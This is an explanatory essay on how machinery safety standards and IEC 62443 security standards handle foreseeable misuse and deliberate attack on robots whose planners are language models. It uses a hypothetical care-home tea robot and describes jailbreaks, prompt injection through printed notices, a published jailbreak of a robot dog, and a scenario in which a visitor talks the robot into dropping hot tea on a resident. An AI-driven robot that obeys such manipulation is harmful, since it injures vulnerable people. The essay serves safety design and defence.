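# Reasonably foreseeable misuse, intentional attack and jailbroken planners in robot and vehicle standards

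## Safety standards, security standards and robots that take instructions in words

Machinery safety standards are published agreements on how designers should find and reduce the dangers in a machine. They cover faults, wear and predictable misuse, while security standards cover deliberate attacks. A conventional factory robot runs a fixed program, and anyone who wants it to do something else has to change the program. Some newer robots take orders in ordinary speech, which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns into a series of actions. A person can try to make such a robot do something harmful just by talking to it. It is not obvious whether that person is misusing the robot or attacking it, and the answer affects which rules the maker has to follow.

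### A robot in a care home

A hypothetical care home has one mobile robot with a wheeled base, a tray, a single arm with a gripper, cameras, and a microphone for spoken orders. It mainly carries tea, coffee and soup from the kitchen to the residents. It connects wirelessly to the home's network, and the maker sends software updates over that connection. Staff give it most of its orders, but residents give it orders too, and some of them are frail, hard of hearing or living with dementia. The microphone also picks up the voices of visitors, including children.

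This machine is hypothetical, but its parts exist. A news agency report, Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), describes a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that can bring a patient a bottle of water, guide patients to treatment or stand in for a doctor working remotely. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a robot in domestic use, but calls the helpful and lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream".

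### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The near-boiling tea on the robot's tray is a hazard even when the corridor is empty, and a resident who comes within reach of the tray is in a hazardous situation. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare but disabling scald may be a greater risk than a common bruise. The standard excludes damage to property, so a robot that breaks crockery is covered only if someone could get cut.

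Under ISO 12100, the designer takes five steps in order: set the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each, judge whether the risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. The limits include the intended use, meaning use in line with the maker's instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is roughly use that the designer did not intend but could have predicted. The designer may never estimate the risk from a hazard that arises only from use outside these limits. The assessment covers people near the machine as well as its operators, and the standard names visitors and members of the public, including children, as people likely to know very little about the machine's hazards.

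Risk reduction follows a set order. The first step is inherently safe design, which means changing the machine so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. The maker of the care-home robot could, for instance, build it to refuse any cup hot enough to scald. The second is safeguarding against hazards that design cannot remove, such as with a sensor that stops the arm when a person gets too close. The last is information for use, meaning warnings and instructions, which help only if people follow them. The risk that remains after these steps is the residual risk. This ranking suits the problem here because cooler tea protects a resident whether the cup tips because of a worn gripper, a child's elbow or a malicious instruction.

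Some protective measures depend on the machine's controls working. ISO 12100 defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Examples are a monitored speed limit and a stop triggered by a proximity sensor. The part of the controls that carries out such functions is called the safety-related control system, and engineers build it to a stated level of reliability.

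### How the standards fit together, and what they do in law

ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, which gives concepts and principles for machinery in general. A type-B standard covers one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many kinds of machine, as ISO 13850 does for emergency stops. A type-C standard sets detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, as ISO 10218-1 does for industrial robots. Where a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence. The nearest type-C standard for a tea-carrying robot in a care home is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. If the type-C standard does not cover a hazard, the designer falls back on the general procedure in ISO 12100.

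These documents are voluntary, but in the European Union some of them carry legal weight as harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has adopted at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A manufacturer may instead prove compliance by other means, which usually takes more work. The letters EN in front of a number, as in EN ISO 10218-1:2025, show that European bodies have adopted the text, but not that it is harmonised. Because the presumption applies only to what the standard covers, a manufacturer who follows a standard that does not address malicious speech gains no presumption on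 that point.

### Protecting people from the machine, and the machine from people

English has separate words for safety and security, but German uses *Sicherheit* for both. At a London conference on transport cybersecurity, Tony Bull of Notitia Salu defined security as protecting the system from its environment, and safety as protecting the environment from the system. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Safety & Security* (2012) describes this as perhaps the best definition available. It also gives another, in which safety guards against accidents and security against intentional damage.

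The two versions of the distinction usually lead to the same classification. A thief who copies files from a server acts on purpose, and the server needs protecting, so the theft is a security matter under both. For the care-home robot, the results differ. If a visitor talks it into tipping tea over a resident, the act is a security matter under one version because it is intentional, and a safety matter under the other because the resident, not the robot, needs protecting.

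Robotics researchers have noticed that safety and security overlap. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a robot's laser rangefinder, and that either can lead to a collision. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat a misread obstacle as a safety failure if it happens naturally, and as a safety failure caused by a security failure if an attacker is responsible. They recommend recording the adversary, the point of entry, the security objective and the physical consequence separately. That seems right, because it is hard to tell from the injury alone what a designer should have done.

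Separate committees write safety and security standards largely because the two kinds of work developed at different times and in different professions. ISO's technical committee 199 prepared ISO 12100, a safety standard. The main industrial security series, IEC 62443, began in 2007 with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation, according to Microchip's *About ISA/IEC 62443*; the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later produced it. The society had another committee, ISA84, for safety, and Automation World's *Security and safety follow parallel paths* reports that ISA99 hoped to draw on the decades of experience already behind safety practice. However, Menon and Vidalis observe that the two fields assess threats with different techniques and accept risk on different criteria, and that some safety habits, such as reliance on redundancy, work poorly for security.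 A second identical controller is a good defence against a random fault in the first, but an attacker who can get into one can probably get into both.

On probability, safety and security analysts differ mainly in the evidence they have. An engineer can count how often a gripper wears out, but an attacker chooses when to act and may try again with better wording. *The clash of safety and security*, in Control, says that safety analysts weigh severity against likelihood, whereas security analysts assume that an incident will eventually happen. This difference is somewhat smaller than the article suggests, because ISO 12100 also assumes that a hazard will eventually lead to harm if nobody addresses it.

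Safety standards writers have started to add security to their basic standard, ISO 12100. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft revision on 20 July 2026. According to the preview in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), the draft keeps the existing definitions of harm, hazard and risk and adds one for cybersecurity. The new definition concerns protecting the control system from attack or unauthorised access that could lead to a hazardous situation, though a visitor who speaks to a machine built to take spoken orders has not obviously gained unauthorised access.

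### From a spoken order to a moving arm

Suppose a carer says, "Take Mr Hale his tea." On a robot with a language-model planner, the order passes through five stages:

1. The microphone picks up the instruction, and speech-recognition software turns it into text.
2. The planner, a language model, receives that text together with the maker's standing instructions, a list of what the robot can do, and information from the sensors. It produces a plan: go to the kitchen, pick up the cup, go to Mr Hale's room, offer him the cup.
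3. The planner carries out each step by calling a skill, which is a ready-made ability such as driving to a named place or grasping an object. Some skills are ordinary code. Others are themselves AI models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.
4. The motion controller converts the skill's output into wheel speeds and joint movements and drives the motors.
5. The safety-related control system compares the movement with fixed limits, for example on speed or on distance from a person, and slows or stops the robot if it exceeds them. In a conventional design this system runs separately from the planner, and it has no input for words.

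Commercial products already follow this pattern. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, released in April, as a robot's high-level reasoning model, which carries out tasks by calling tools. Those tools include action models and functions that outside developers define (SiliconANGLE, *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands*, 2026). Its successor, announced in July, can also detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close (Google DeepMind, 2026). To a bystander, that stop would look just like the one in stage five, but the new model's stop depends on the output of a reasoning model, which is the component that an attacker's words reach.

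Liu and colleagues write the whole loop in symbols. Without the time subscripts, it runs:

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

Here u is the user's task, m is memory and retrieved text, and o is what the sensors observe. From these the system forms a picture of the world (s), reasons internally (h), makes a plan (p) and issues an executable action (a). The action changes the state of the robot (r) and then the physical surroundings (x), which the sensors observe again. The notation is useful for showing where different attacks enter the system.

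### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and break-ins

A jailbreak enters at u. It is input designed to get a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the primary user of the system. The visitor in the care home might present a dangerous request as part of a story or a game, or build up to it in small steps over several minutes. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) reported the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use, a robot dog that they could reach only through voice queries.

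Prompt injection enters at m or o. Someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. For a robot, this material can be physical. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) gives the examples of a printed notice on a counter, a label on an appliance and a sign on a wall. The camera may read the notice correctly, but the planner treats it as an order. NIST attributes this to language models taking data and instructions through the same channel, and adds that the legitimate user is often the victim. Usage varies, and NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection by the user, which overlaps with jailbreaking. The narrower sense of hidden instructions is more useful here because it distinguishes the person talking to the robot from a person who left a note in its path.

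An intruder who breaks into the robot's software, by contrast, exploits a programming flaw or uses a stolen password, then changes the program, forges messages between components or sends commands straight to the motors. In the symbols above, that can mean replacing a or r without changing u. An investigator may later find an altered file or a forged message, whereas after a jailbreak every component may be running as the maker shipped it. Some attacks combine the two, as when an intruder gets into the robot's task queue and adds a malicious sentence to the next order. Liu and colleagues classify these by the trust boundary the attacker crossed first, so a malicious spoken order counts as an attack through the instruction channel even if it ends in a dangerous command to the arm.

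Liu and colleagues list three conditions that must hold before a harmful order leads to harm: the model must accept the intent, the planner must produce a plan that serves it, and the robot must be able to carry the plan out. Many attacks that succeed as text never lead to a harmful action, because the robot lacks the skill, cannot reach the object or runs into its own collision limits. Tests that measure only whether the model refused therefore overstate the danger. These physical limits offer less protection with the care-home robot, because carrying a cup to someone and opening the gripper are both part of its normal work.

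It is hard to establish how often people attack language-model systems in this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) put prompt injection, defined broadly to include hostile input from users, at the top of its 2026 list of risks, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it hard enough to keep clean examples out of public databases, which is plausible but hard to check. It advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will fail at some point, and to restrict what the model can do and what its output can reach. NIST likewise suggests that designers assume the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. A robot maker who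 follows this advice would focus less on the planner's refusals and more on the skills it can call and the safety functions beneath them.

The visitor from the earlier example is alone in the lounge with the robot and a sleeping resident. The visitor has no password and has not tampered with the software. After the visitor talks to it for a few minutes, the robot picks up a full cup, holds it over the resident and lets go. Which standard, if any, requires the manufacturer to plan for someone who deliberately talks the robot into hurting a person?

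## What counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse of a machine or robot

The visitor in the lounge is clearly not using the robot as its manual directs, so the manufacturer's duty depends first on what counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### The wording of the definition

ISO 12100:2010 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a machine "in a way not intended by the designer" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, has nearly the same definition, but refers to a product or system instead of a machine and to the supplier instead of the designer. A note adds that predictable behaviour includes the behaviour of all types of users, for example elderly people, children and people with disabilities. According to a second note, people who work on consumer safety increasingly use "reasonably foreseeable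 use" for both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

The third draft of the revised ISO 12100, from July 2026, which Certifico previews, keeps the definition of misuse word for word but slightly changes the definition of intended use. The 2010 edition defined intended use as use in accordance with the information "provided in the instructions". The draft omits those words, and information for use can include signs and signals as well as text. A notice on the robot's tray saying that only staff may give orders would then more clearly help to define the intended use.

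A machine can be misused only if someone is using it. The second draft of the revision, which ISO (2025) circulated the previous October, includes the general public among the possible users, so a visitor can be one. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) defines a command device as one that enables an operator or user to control the robot, which seems to include a microphone that picks up spoken orders. Talking to the care-home robot is therefore a way of using it, but pushing it down the stairs probably is not.

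The designer must also not have intended the use. The manufacturer partly decides what counts as intended use, because it writes the information for use, but it gains little by defining intended use narrowly. If the manual says that only staff may give the robot orders, a resident who asks it for tea is misusing it, and almost any designer could predict that. The designer therefore has to deal with the resident's request whether it counts as intended use or as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

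Because misuse must be "readily predictable" to count, a designer need not imagine everything a person could conceivably do. There is no numerical threshold, and nobody needs to have misused the machine that way before. Under the 2025 draft, designers should not presume that a risk is low because there is no accident history, which matters for new kinds of machine. The definition contains nothing about whether the person acts by accident or on purpose, or what the person hopes to achieve.

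### Where misuse enters the risk assessment

Designers first consider misuse in the assessment when they set the limits of the machine. To set them, they consider the machine's operating modes, where it will be used, and the age, strength, sight, hearing and training of the people involved. Misuse also affects the time limits, since people who habitually overload a gripper will wear it out sooner.

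Reasonably foreseeable misuse comes up again at hazard identification, where the 2025 draft gives examples of the behaviour to look for. People lose control of machines, especially mobile ones. They react by reflex when something goes wrong, as a carer might by grabbing the robot's arm when a cup tilts. They also lose concentration, and a distracted carer might send the soup to the wrong room. A carer who takes the "path of least resistance" may stack four cups on a tray meant for two, and one under pressure to keep the machine running may restart it after a fault without finding out why it stopped.

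The draft also lists the behaviour of children and disabled people. A designer should therefore expect a child to try to ride on the robot's base, and a resident with dementia to order tea several times in a night. The last example is an untrained or inexperienced operator who accidentally disables a safety function. An agency worker might do this by hanging a tea towel over a sensor.

Once the designer has identified a hazard from misuse, they estimate its risk as they would for any other hazard, by considering how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid the harm. ISO also requires designers to consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if its probability is not high. If hot soup could spill on a frail person who cannot move out of the way, that harm is a serious burn.

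The order of risk reduction is also the same. Information for use may not replace a design change or a safeguard, and neither may users' training or experience where the designer could practicably do something better. For instance, the manufacturer of the care-home robot could not deal with the overloaded tray just by printing "two cups only" on it. The manufacturer would first have to consider a tray with two recesses and no flat surface for a third cup.

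### People who defeat safeguards on purpose

Misuse in these standards already includes some deliberate acts. The carer who stacks four cups, for example, knows how many the tray is meant to hold. The clearest case is defeat, which means making a safeguard ineffective on purpose. The safeguard is often an interlock, a device that prevents a machine's dangerous functions from running under certain conditions, such as while a guard is open.

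Under the 2025 draft of ISO 12100, the designer has to consider how and why someone might defeat or get round a protective measure. People may do so because the measure is unreliable, slows the work, is difficult to use, prevents a task or interferes with something else they want to do. They may also not recognise what it is for, or not accept that it is suitable.

The draft also warns that measures that depend on programmable electronics can offer extra ways to bypass them unless the designer restricts access to the safety-related software. The designer has to identify where safety-related functions are not separate from the machine's other functions. If the care-home robot were kept from serving scalding tea only by a sentence in the planner's standing instructions, that limit would have almost no separation from the robot's other functions, because the same model would take the orders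 and apply the limit.

ISO 14119, the type-B standard on interlocking devices, gives designers a procedure for dealing with people's motives for defeating a safeguard. The designer first chooses and mounts the interlock properly, then goes through the tasks people do in each operating mode. For each task, the designer asks whether a person can do it with the safeguard working, and whether it would be faster or more convenient without the safeguard. If there is a reason to defeat the safeguard, the designer tries to remove that reason by changing the machine. If some reason remains, the designer makes defeat harder, for example by placing the switch out of reach, using a coded switch that responds only to its own counterpart, or having the control system check that the switch behaves plausibly.

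Suppose the care-home robot has a lid over its tray to keep hot drinks from splashing people. A magnet in the lid operates a switch that stops the robot from driving while the lid is open. Opening and closing the lid takes 15 seconds per resident, which adds five minutes to a tea round for 20 residents. By the end of the first week, someone has taped a fridge magnet over the switch so that the robot will drive with the lid open.

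A designer who had followed ISO 14119 would have looked at each task separately. People have little reason to interfere with the lid while the robot is being loaded in the kitchen or driving along the corridor. They have more reason during serving, because the robot often has to move only a metre to the next chair. The designer could remove most of this incentive by letting the robot move between chairs with the lid open, too slowly to spill anything, and requiring a closed lid only in the corridor. The lid would also need to be high enough for the home's crockery, because a teapot that didn't fit would give people a reason to interfere again. Because some incentive might remain, the designer could also fit a coded switch and have the control system report a fault if the tray has emptied but the lid has apparently never opened.

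Misuse can be deliberate and still be reasonably foreseeable. The carer with the fridge magnet acts on purpose and knows what the lid is for, but the designer still has to plan for this because the motive is predictable. The carer wants to finish the round on time, and the machine itself creates the reason to cheat, so anyone who studies the round can predict it. A wish to hurt someone, however, usually comes from outside the machine, and improving the lid will not remove it.

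Whether misuse is reasonably foreseeable also depends on the means used. ISO 14119 treats defeating an interlock as reasonably foreseeable if it can be done by hand or with readily available objects, such as coins, tape, wire and ordinary tools. It does not require the designer to stop an expert who builds a device to imitate a coded switch.

The visitor in the lounge has an unusual motive but uses very ordinary means. People also use the same words with different motives. A resident who likes scalding hot tea, and who uses those words to get the planner to ignore its temperature limit, has a motive much closer to that of the carer with the magnet than to the visitor's.

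### What the robot standards cover

Whether a standard more specific than ISO 12100 applies to a robot depends mainly on where the robot works and who else is there.

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots, as incomplete machines | Service, healthcare and consumer robots; hazards from travel on a mobile platform | Published February 2025 |
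| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Integration of industrial robots into complete applications and cells | Workplaces open to the public | Published 2025 |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots that move on the ground | Industrial robots, medical devices, toys, robots faster than 20 km/h | Current edition |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or wearable | As in 2014, plus some cleaning robots and driverless trucks | Final draft |
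| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial mobile robots, including two-legged ones | All non-industrial settings | Committee draft |

ISO 10218-1:2025, the first part of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the significant hazards of intended use and of "specified conditions of misuse which are reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer". This is narrower than the general definition because it includes only specified conditions; other forms of misuse fall under ISO 12100. ISO 10218-2 is for the integrator, the company that combines a robot arm with a gripper, a task and a workplace. The integrator may be able to foresee more than the arm's manufacturer because it knows what the arm will hold and who will stand beside it.

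*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 chapter by chapter. It treats the reference to misuse in the scope of Part 1 as a new principle that tightens the requirements for design and risk assessment. The reference is new to the scope, but ISO 12100 has included the same concept since 2010, so a designer who already followed that standard may notice little difference.

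ISO 10218 is concerned with misuse by a fairly narrow group of people, because it applies to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Robot designers have to consider a tired or hurried employee, but not a six-year-old. The care-home robot falls outside the standard because residents and visitors have access to it. That robot also moves about, and although ISO 10218-1 counts an arm fixed to a mobile platform as an industrial robot, it excludes the hazards that come from the platform's movement.

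ISO 13482 is a better fit for a tea-carrying robot. Its first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers personal care robots that are properly installed and maintained, and used for their intended purpose or "under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". This wording is looser than that of ISO 10218 and does not explicitly mention misuse. The standard excludes medical devices. A tea-carrying robot is not one, but a manufacturer who sold the same machine to give out medicines might need a different standard.

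BSI, the British standards body, says ISO 13482 is being revised partly because the market has grown and service robots now come in many types, each with its own hazards. The draft that ISO put to a vote in 2024 covers professional as well as personal service robots. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on robots that use lifts.

The draft's scope does not mention misuse either, but the draft takes its terms from ISO 12100. A footnote to the draft's list of references requires designers to consider whether the numerical data in two other standards suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. One of those standards uses people's approach speed to set the distance between a safeguard and a hazard, and a designer cannot assume that a resident with a walking frame or a running child approaches at the same speed as a factory worker. The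 draft also has a section on autonomous decisions and actions. Its user interface requirements include protection against unauthorised use, so its drafters evidently expected unauthorised people to try to operate these robots.

### Standards still in preparation

The final draft of the second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was ready for formal approval on 24 July 2025. The edition was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for buyers of humanoid robots. An ISO standard begins as a committee draft, then becomes a draft international standard and then a final draft. The draft international standard needs the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and the final draft needs the same majority in a confirmation vote (ISO, 2026). Until the new edition appears,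 manufacturers have to work with the 2014 one.

Standards for humanoid robots are further behind. The one most likely to cover a humanoid that walks around a factory is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which is for robots that need active control to stay balanced. A two-legged robot may fall over when someone cuts its power, a problem that older standards could mostly ignore. ISO 25785-1 is still a committee draft, and Le Fil Robotique found no announced publication date. Its wording on misuse matches that of ISO 10218-1, and it too applies only where the public has no free access.

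A humanoid in a care home would therefore fall outside ISO 25785-1 even after publication, and its manufacturer would have to use ISO 13482 instead. Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to settle where a robot will work, what it will do and who will be around it before they talk to a manufacturer, since one humanoid can come under different standards in different jobs. This advice makes sense for foreseeable misuse, because the same machine will be used around trained adults in one building and confused or curious people in another.

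ISO's robotics committee is also working on a type-B standard, ISO 25874, that would set safety requirements common to both settings. The scope in the working draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* allows for people of any age or ability around service robots. That draft was at an early stage in January 2026.

Manufacturers already sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, and about 7,000 full-size humanoids, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation lists safety standards among the challenges holding humanoids back. INRS, the French occupational safety institute, warns in *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026) that companies are selling autonomous machines as compliant although the technology has not fully matured.

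China is writing its own standards for humanoid robots. Its market regulator recently approved six national standards, including one on how the robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has proposed writing at least 100 by 2028, in areas that include safety governance and ethics.

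Research may not fill the gap quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with less attention to standards, cybersecurity, and social and ethical questions.

### How far the designer's duty should extend

ISO 12100 does not require designers to treat everything a malicious person might do with a machine as foreseeable misuse. If it did, the designer of almost any useful tool would fail, because a knife that can cut meat can also cut a person, and the care-home robot that can hand someone a cup of tea can also pour it over them. The standard aims for tolerable risk, meaning risk that people accept in a given context based on society's current values. The designer has to put safety first, but must also consider whether the machine can still do its job.

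A limit also makes practical sense. A designer can watch a tea round and list the shortcuts that staff are likely to take, but nobody can write a comparable list for people who are trying to think of something new. Protecting against those people also makes the robot harder for everyone else to use. If staff had to enter a passcode before the robot served each cup, they would soon write the code on the tray, and the manufacturer would have created the kind of incentive that ISO 14119 tries to remove.

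What designers are expected to foresee has widened over time, often to include behaviour that an earlier generation might have blamed on the user. For example, CEN/CENELEC's *Child Safety* (2009), a guide from two European standards bodies, covers foreseeable misuse within the normal behaviour of children up to 14, even with products that are not intended for children but are within their easy reach. The 2009 edition of ISO's toy standard has a section of "reasonably foreseeable abuse tests". KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, even describes foreseeable misuse as "the expected use" in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, and wants standards to cover it alongside intended use.

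What people can foresee also depends on what they know. Before anyone had jailbroken a commercial robot, a manufacturer could reasonably have said that it had not thought of this. That excuse has been much weaker since Robey and colleagues published their jailbreak of a robot dog in 2024.

This history shows that what counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse can change, but not that it now includes malice. Standards writers have extended foreseeability to people who are younger, less able, more hurried or more careless than the ideal user, and to those who cheat for convenience. They have been much more reluctant to include people who mean to do harm, and ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), another guide to child safety, excludes intentional harm outright. The definition in ISO 12100 could be read more broadly because it has no test of motive, but the examples in the draft revision suggest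 the narrower reading, since none of them involves a person who wants to hurt somebody.

The argument about determined wrongdoers is strongest for attacks that take skill, time or special equipment, and weaker for the visitor, who needed only a few minutes of conversation through the robot's normal controls. ISO 14119 already requires the designer of an interlock to consider people who are willing to defeat it with a screwdriver. It would be odd to expect less of the designer of a robot that someone can turn against a resident without tools, unless the visitor's motive alone puts the act outside the safety standards.

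## How IEC 62443 grades intentional attacks

Safety standards mostly leave out people who mean to do harm. IEC 62443, a series of industrial security standards that the energy sector has also adopted, according to IEC, is mainly concerned with them. ISO 12100 sets a single boundary between misuse that a designer can foresee and use that falls outside the assessment. IEC 62443 instead grades attackers on a scale, and the people responsible for a system decide which level of attacker its defences should withstand.

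### Owners, integrators and component makers

The series divides the work among three parties. The asset owner, which runs the equipment, sets up a security programme under IEC 62443-2-1. The integrator, which assembles and maintains the system, follows IEC 62443-2-4 and draws on the system requirements in IEC 62443-3-3. The component maker follows IEC 62443-4-1, on secure development, and IEC 62443-4-2, on the security functions a product must offer. IEC 62443-3-2 covers the risk assessment that connects their work.

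For the tea-carrying robot, the asset owner is the care home, the integrator is whoever installs the robot and connects it to the network, and the component maker is the robot's manufacturer. Few care homes employ a security engineer, so the manufacturer would probably have to do much of the owner's security planning.

The IEC 62443 series is being extended beyond industrial plants, toward settings such as care homes. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment to the component standard, deletes the term "industrial automation and control system" and covers technology that monitors or controls physical things, including equipment for medical "or other activities". The enquiry on the draft closed on 5 June 2026. The wording may still change before publication, which the draft's catalogue entry, *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, lists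 as expected in August 2027.

### Security levels 1 to 4

The draft describes each of the four levels by the kind of person whose misuse it makes less likely to succeed. There is also a level 0 with no requirements.

| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
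| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

"Misuse" is broader here than in the safety standards because it includes deliberate attack from level 2 upwards. Phoenix Contact's *Security levels*, a manufacturer's guide to the published standard, avoids confusion by referring to accidental violation at level 1 and intentional violation at higher levels. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* describes the typical level 2 attacker as an isolated individual with generic skills.

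Level 1 therefore covers many of the same people as ISO 12100, such as a child who presses buttons on the robot's screen or a carer who opens the wrong menu. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), published by ISCI, the body that created the ISASecure certification programme, recommends level 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf products because level 1 does not address intentional attacks.

The visitor in the lounge fits this scale badly because the four attributes rise together, while the visitor combines the simplest means with what may be a very strong motive. Level 2 is the closest match. A manufacturer that aimed for level 4 would mostly gain protection against people with more skill and money, which the visitor doesn't need.

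### Target, capability and achieved levels

A target level is the level that a risk assessment finds necessary for part of a system. A capability level is what a component can provide when properly configured, and an achieved level is what the installed system actually provides. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024) collects these definitions from the standards. If the care-home robot can give each carer a personal PIN, it has a capability level of 2 on that point, but it achieves only level 1 if the home gives everyone the same PIN.

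A component does not have to meet every requirement by itself. IEC (2013) allows compensating countermeasures, which are other measures that make up for what a component lacks. For example, if the robot could not identify people, the home could keep it in a locked kitchen when staff were not using it.

The requirements fall into seven groups, which the series calls foundational requirements:

1. Identification and authentication control: establish who or what is trying to use the system.
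2. Use control: let each user do only what their privileges allow.
3. System integrity: prevent unauthorised changes to software, data and messages.
4. Data confidentiality: keep information from people who should not have it.
5. Restricted data flow: divide the network and limit the traffic between its parts.
6. Timely response to events: record violations and alert the right person.
7. Resource availability: keep essential functions running during an attack.

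The level can differ from group to group, so the full rating is a row of seven numbers. One of IEC's examples is (2,2,2,0,1,1,0), for a part of a system where confidentiality and availability do not matter. The care-home robot would need a higher fourth number, for confidentiality, because its cameras see into residents' rooms. The seventh number, for availability, could be low for its tea deliveries because a carer can always fetch the tea.

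### Zones and conduits in the care home

The method starts with zones. A zone is a group of assets that belong together because of their risk, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones. A reasonable division for the care-home robot, with a single overall target for each zone, would be:

| Zone | What is in it | Target level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Proximity sensors, emergency stop, safety-related control system | 3 |
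| Motion | Motion controller, motors, gripper | 2 |
| Planner | Microphone, cameras, speech recognition, language model, skills | 2 |
| Home network | Wireless router, staff tablets | 2 |
| Manufacturer's servers | Software updates, remote support | 3 |

The safety zone and the servers have higher target security levels because someone who altered the safety zone could turn off the protective stop, and an intruder on the servers might reach every robot the manufacturer has sold.

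The next step is to name the conduits. Inside the robot, one runs from the planner to the motion controller and another from the motion controller to the safety-related control system. Outside it, a wireless conduit connects the robot to the home network, and an internet connection links that network to the manufacturer's servers. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names credentials, cloud services and update channels as likely targets, and all of these belong to the outer conduits. The microphone is an external interface, so the draft's requirements on identifying human users apply to it, as they do to every external interface that people can use. The air between a person and the microphone is not a conduit, because it does not connect two zones.

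The targets then determine which controls are required. At level 2, the robot and the update server have to authenticate each other, and the robot has to check that an update is genuine before installing it. Carers need individual accounts instead of a shared one. At level 3 they would also need a second factor, such as a badge as well as a PIN. An administrator at the home can set each role's permissions. If an attack makes normal operation impossible, the robot's outputs have to go to a predetermined state. The gripper should probably hold its last position, because cutting the power might make it drop the cup.

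IEC warns that security measures should not disable essential functions, including emergency procedures. For example, a resident must be able to press the emergency stop without logging on.

The division into zones matters most around the safety functions. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a transport robot, able to carry up to 250 kg, whose safety controller shared an undivided network with its other devices. An attacker who joined the robot's Wi-Fi could alter the safety program so that the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The manufacturer has since fixed the problem. IEC TS 63074 and EN 50742 now deal specifically with attacks that reach a machine's safety functions.

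### A break-in that fits the standard

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published an attack that takes over the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, covers the G1 EDU on firmware up to version 1.5.2. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the robot's computer without pairing a device or entering a password. The record classifies the weakness as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its severity as high.

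That computer runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). On 1 September, Unitree released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked the fix.

IEC 62443 suits this case well because the attacker had no permission to use the robot and got in through an interface that should have been closed to strangers. Even at level 1, the draft requires a component to restrict each wireless interface to authorised users. An evaluator can test this, and a manufacturer can repair the fault with an update.

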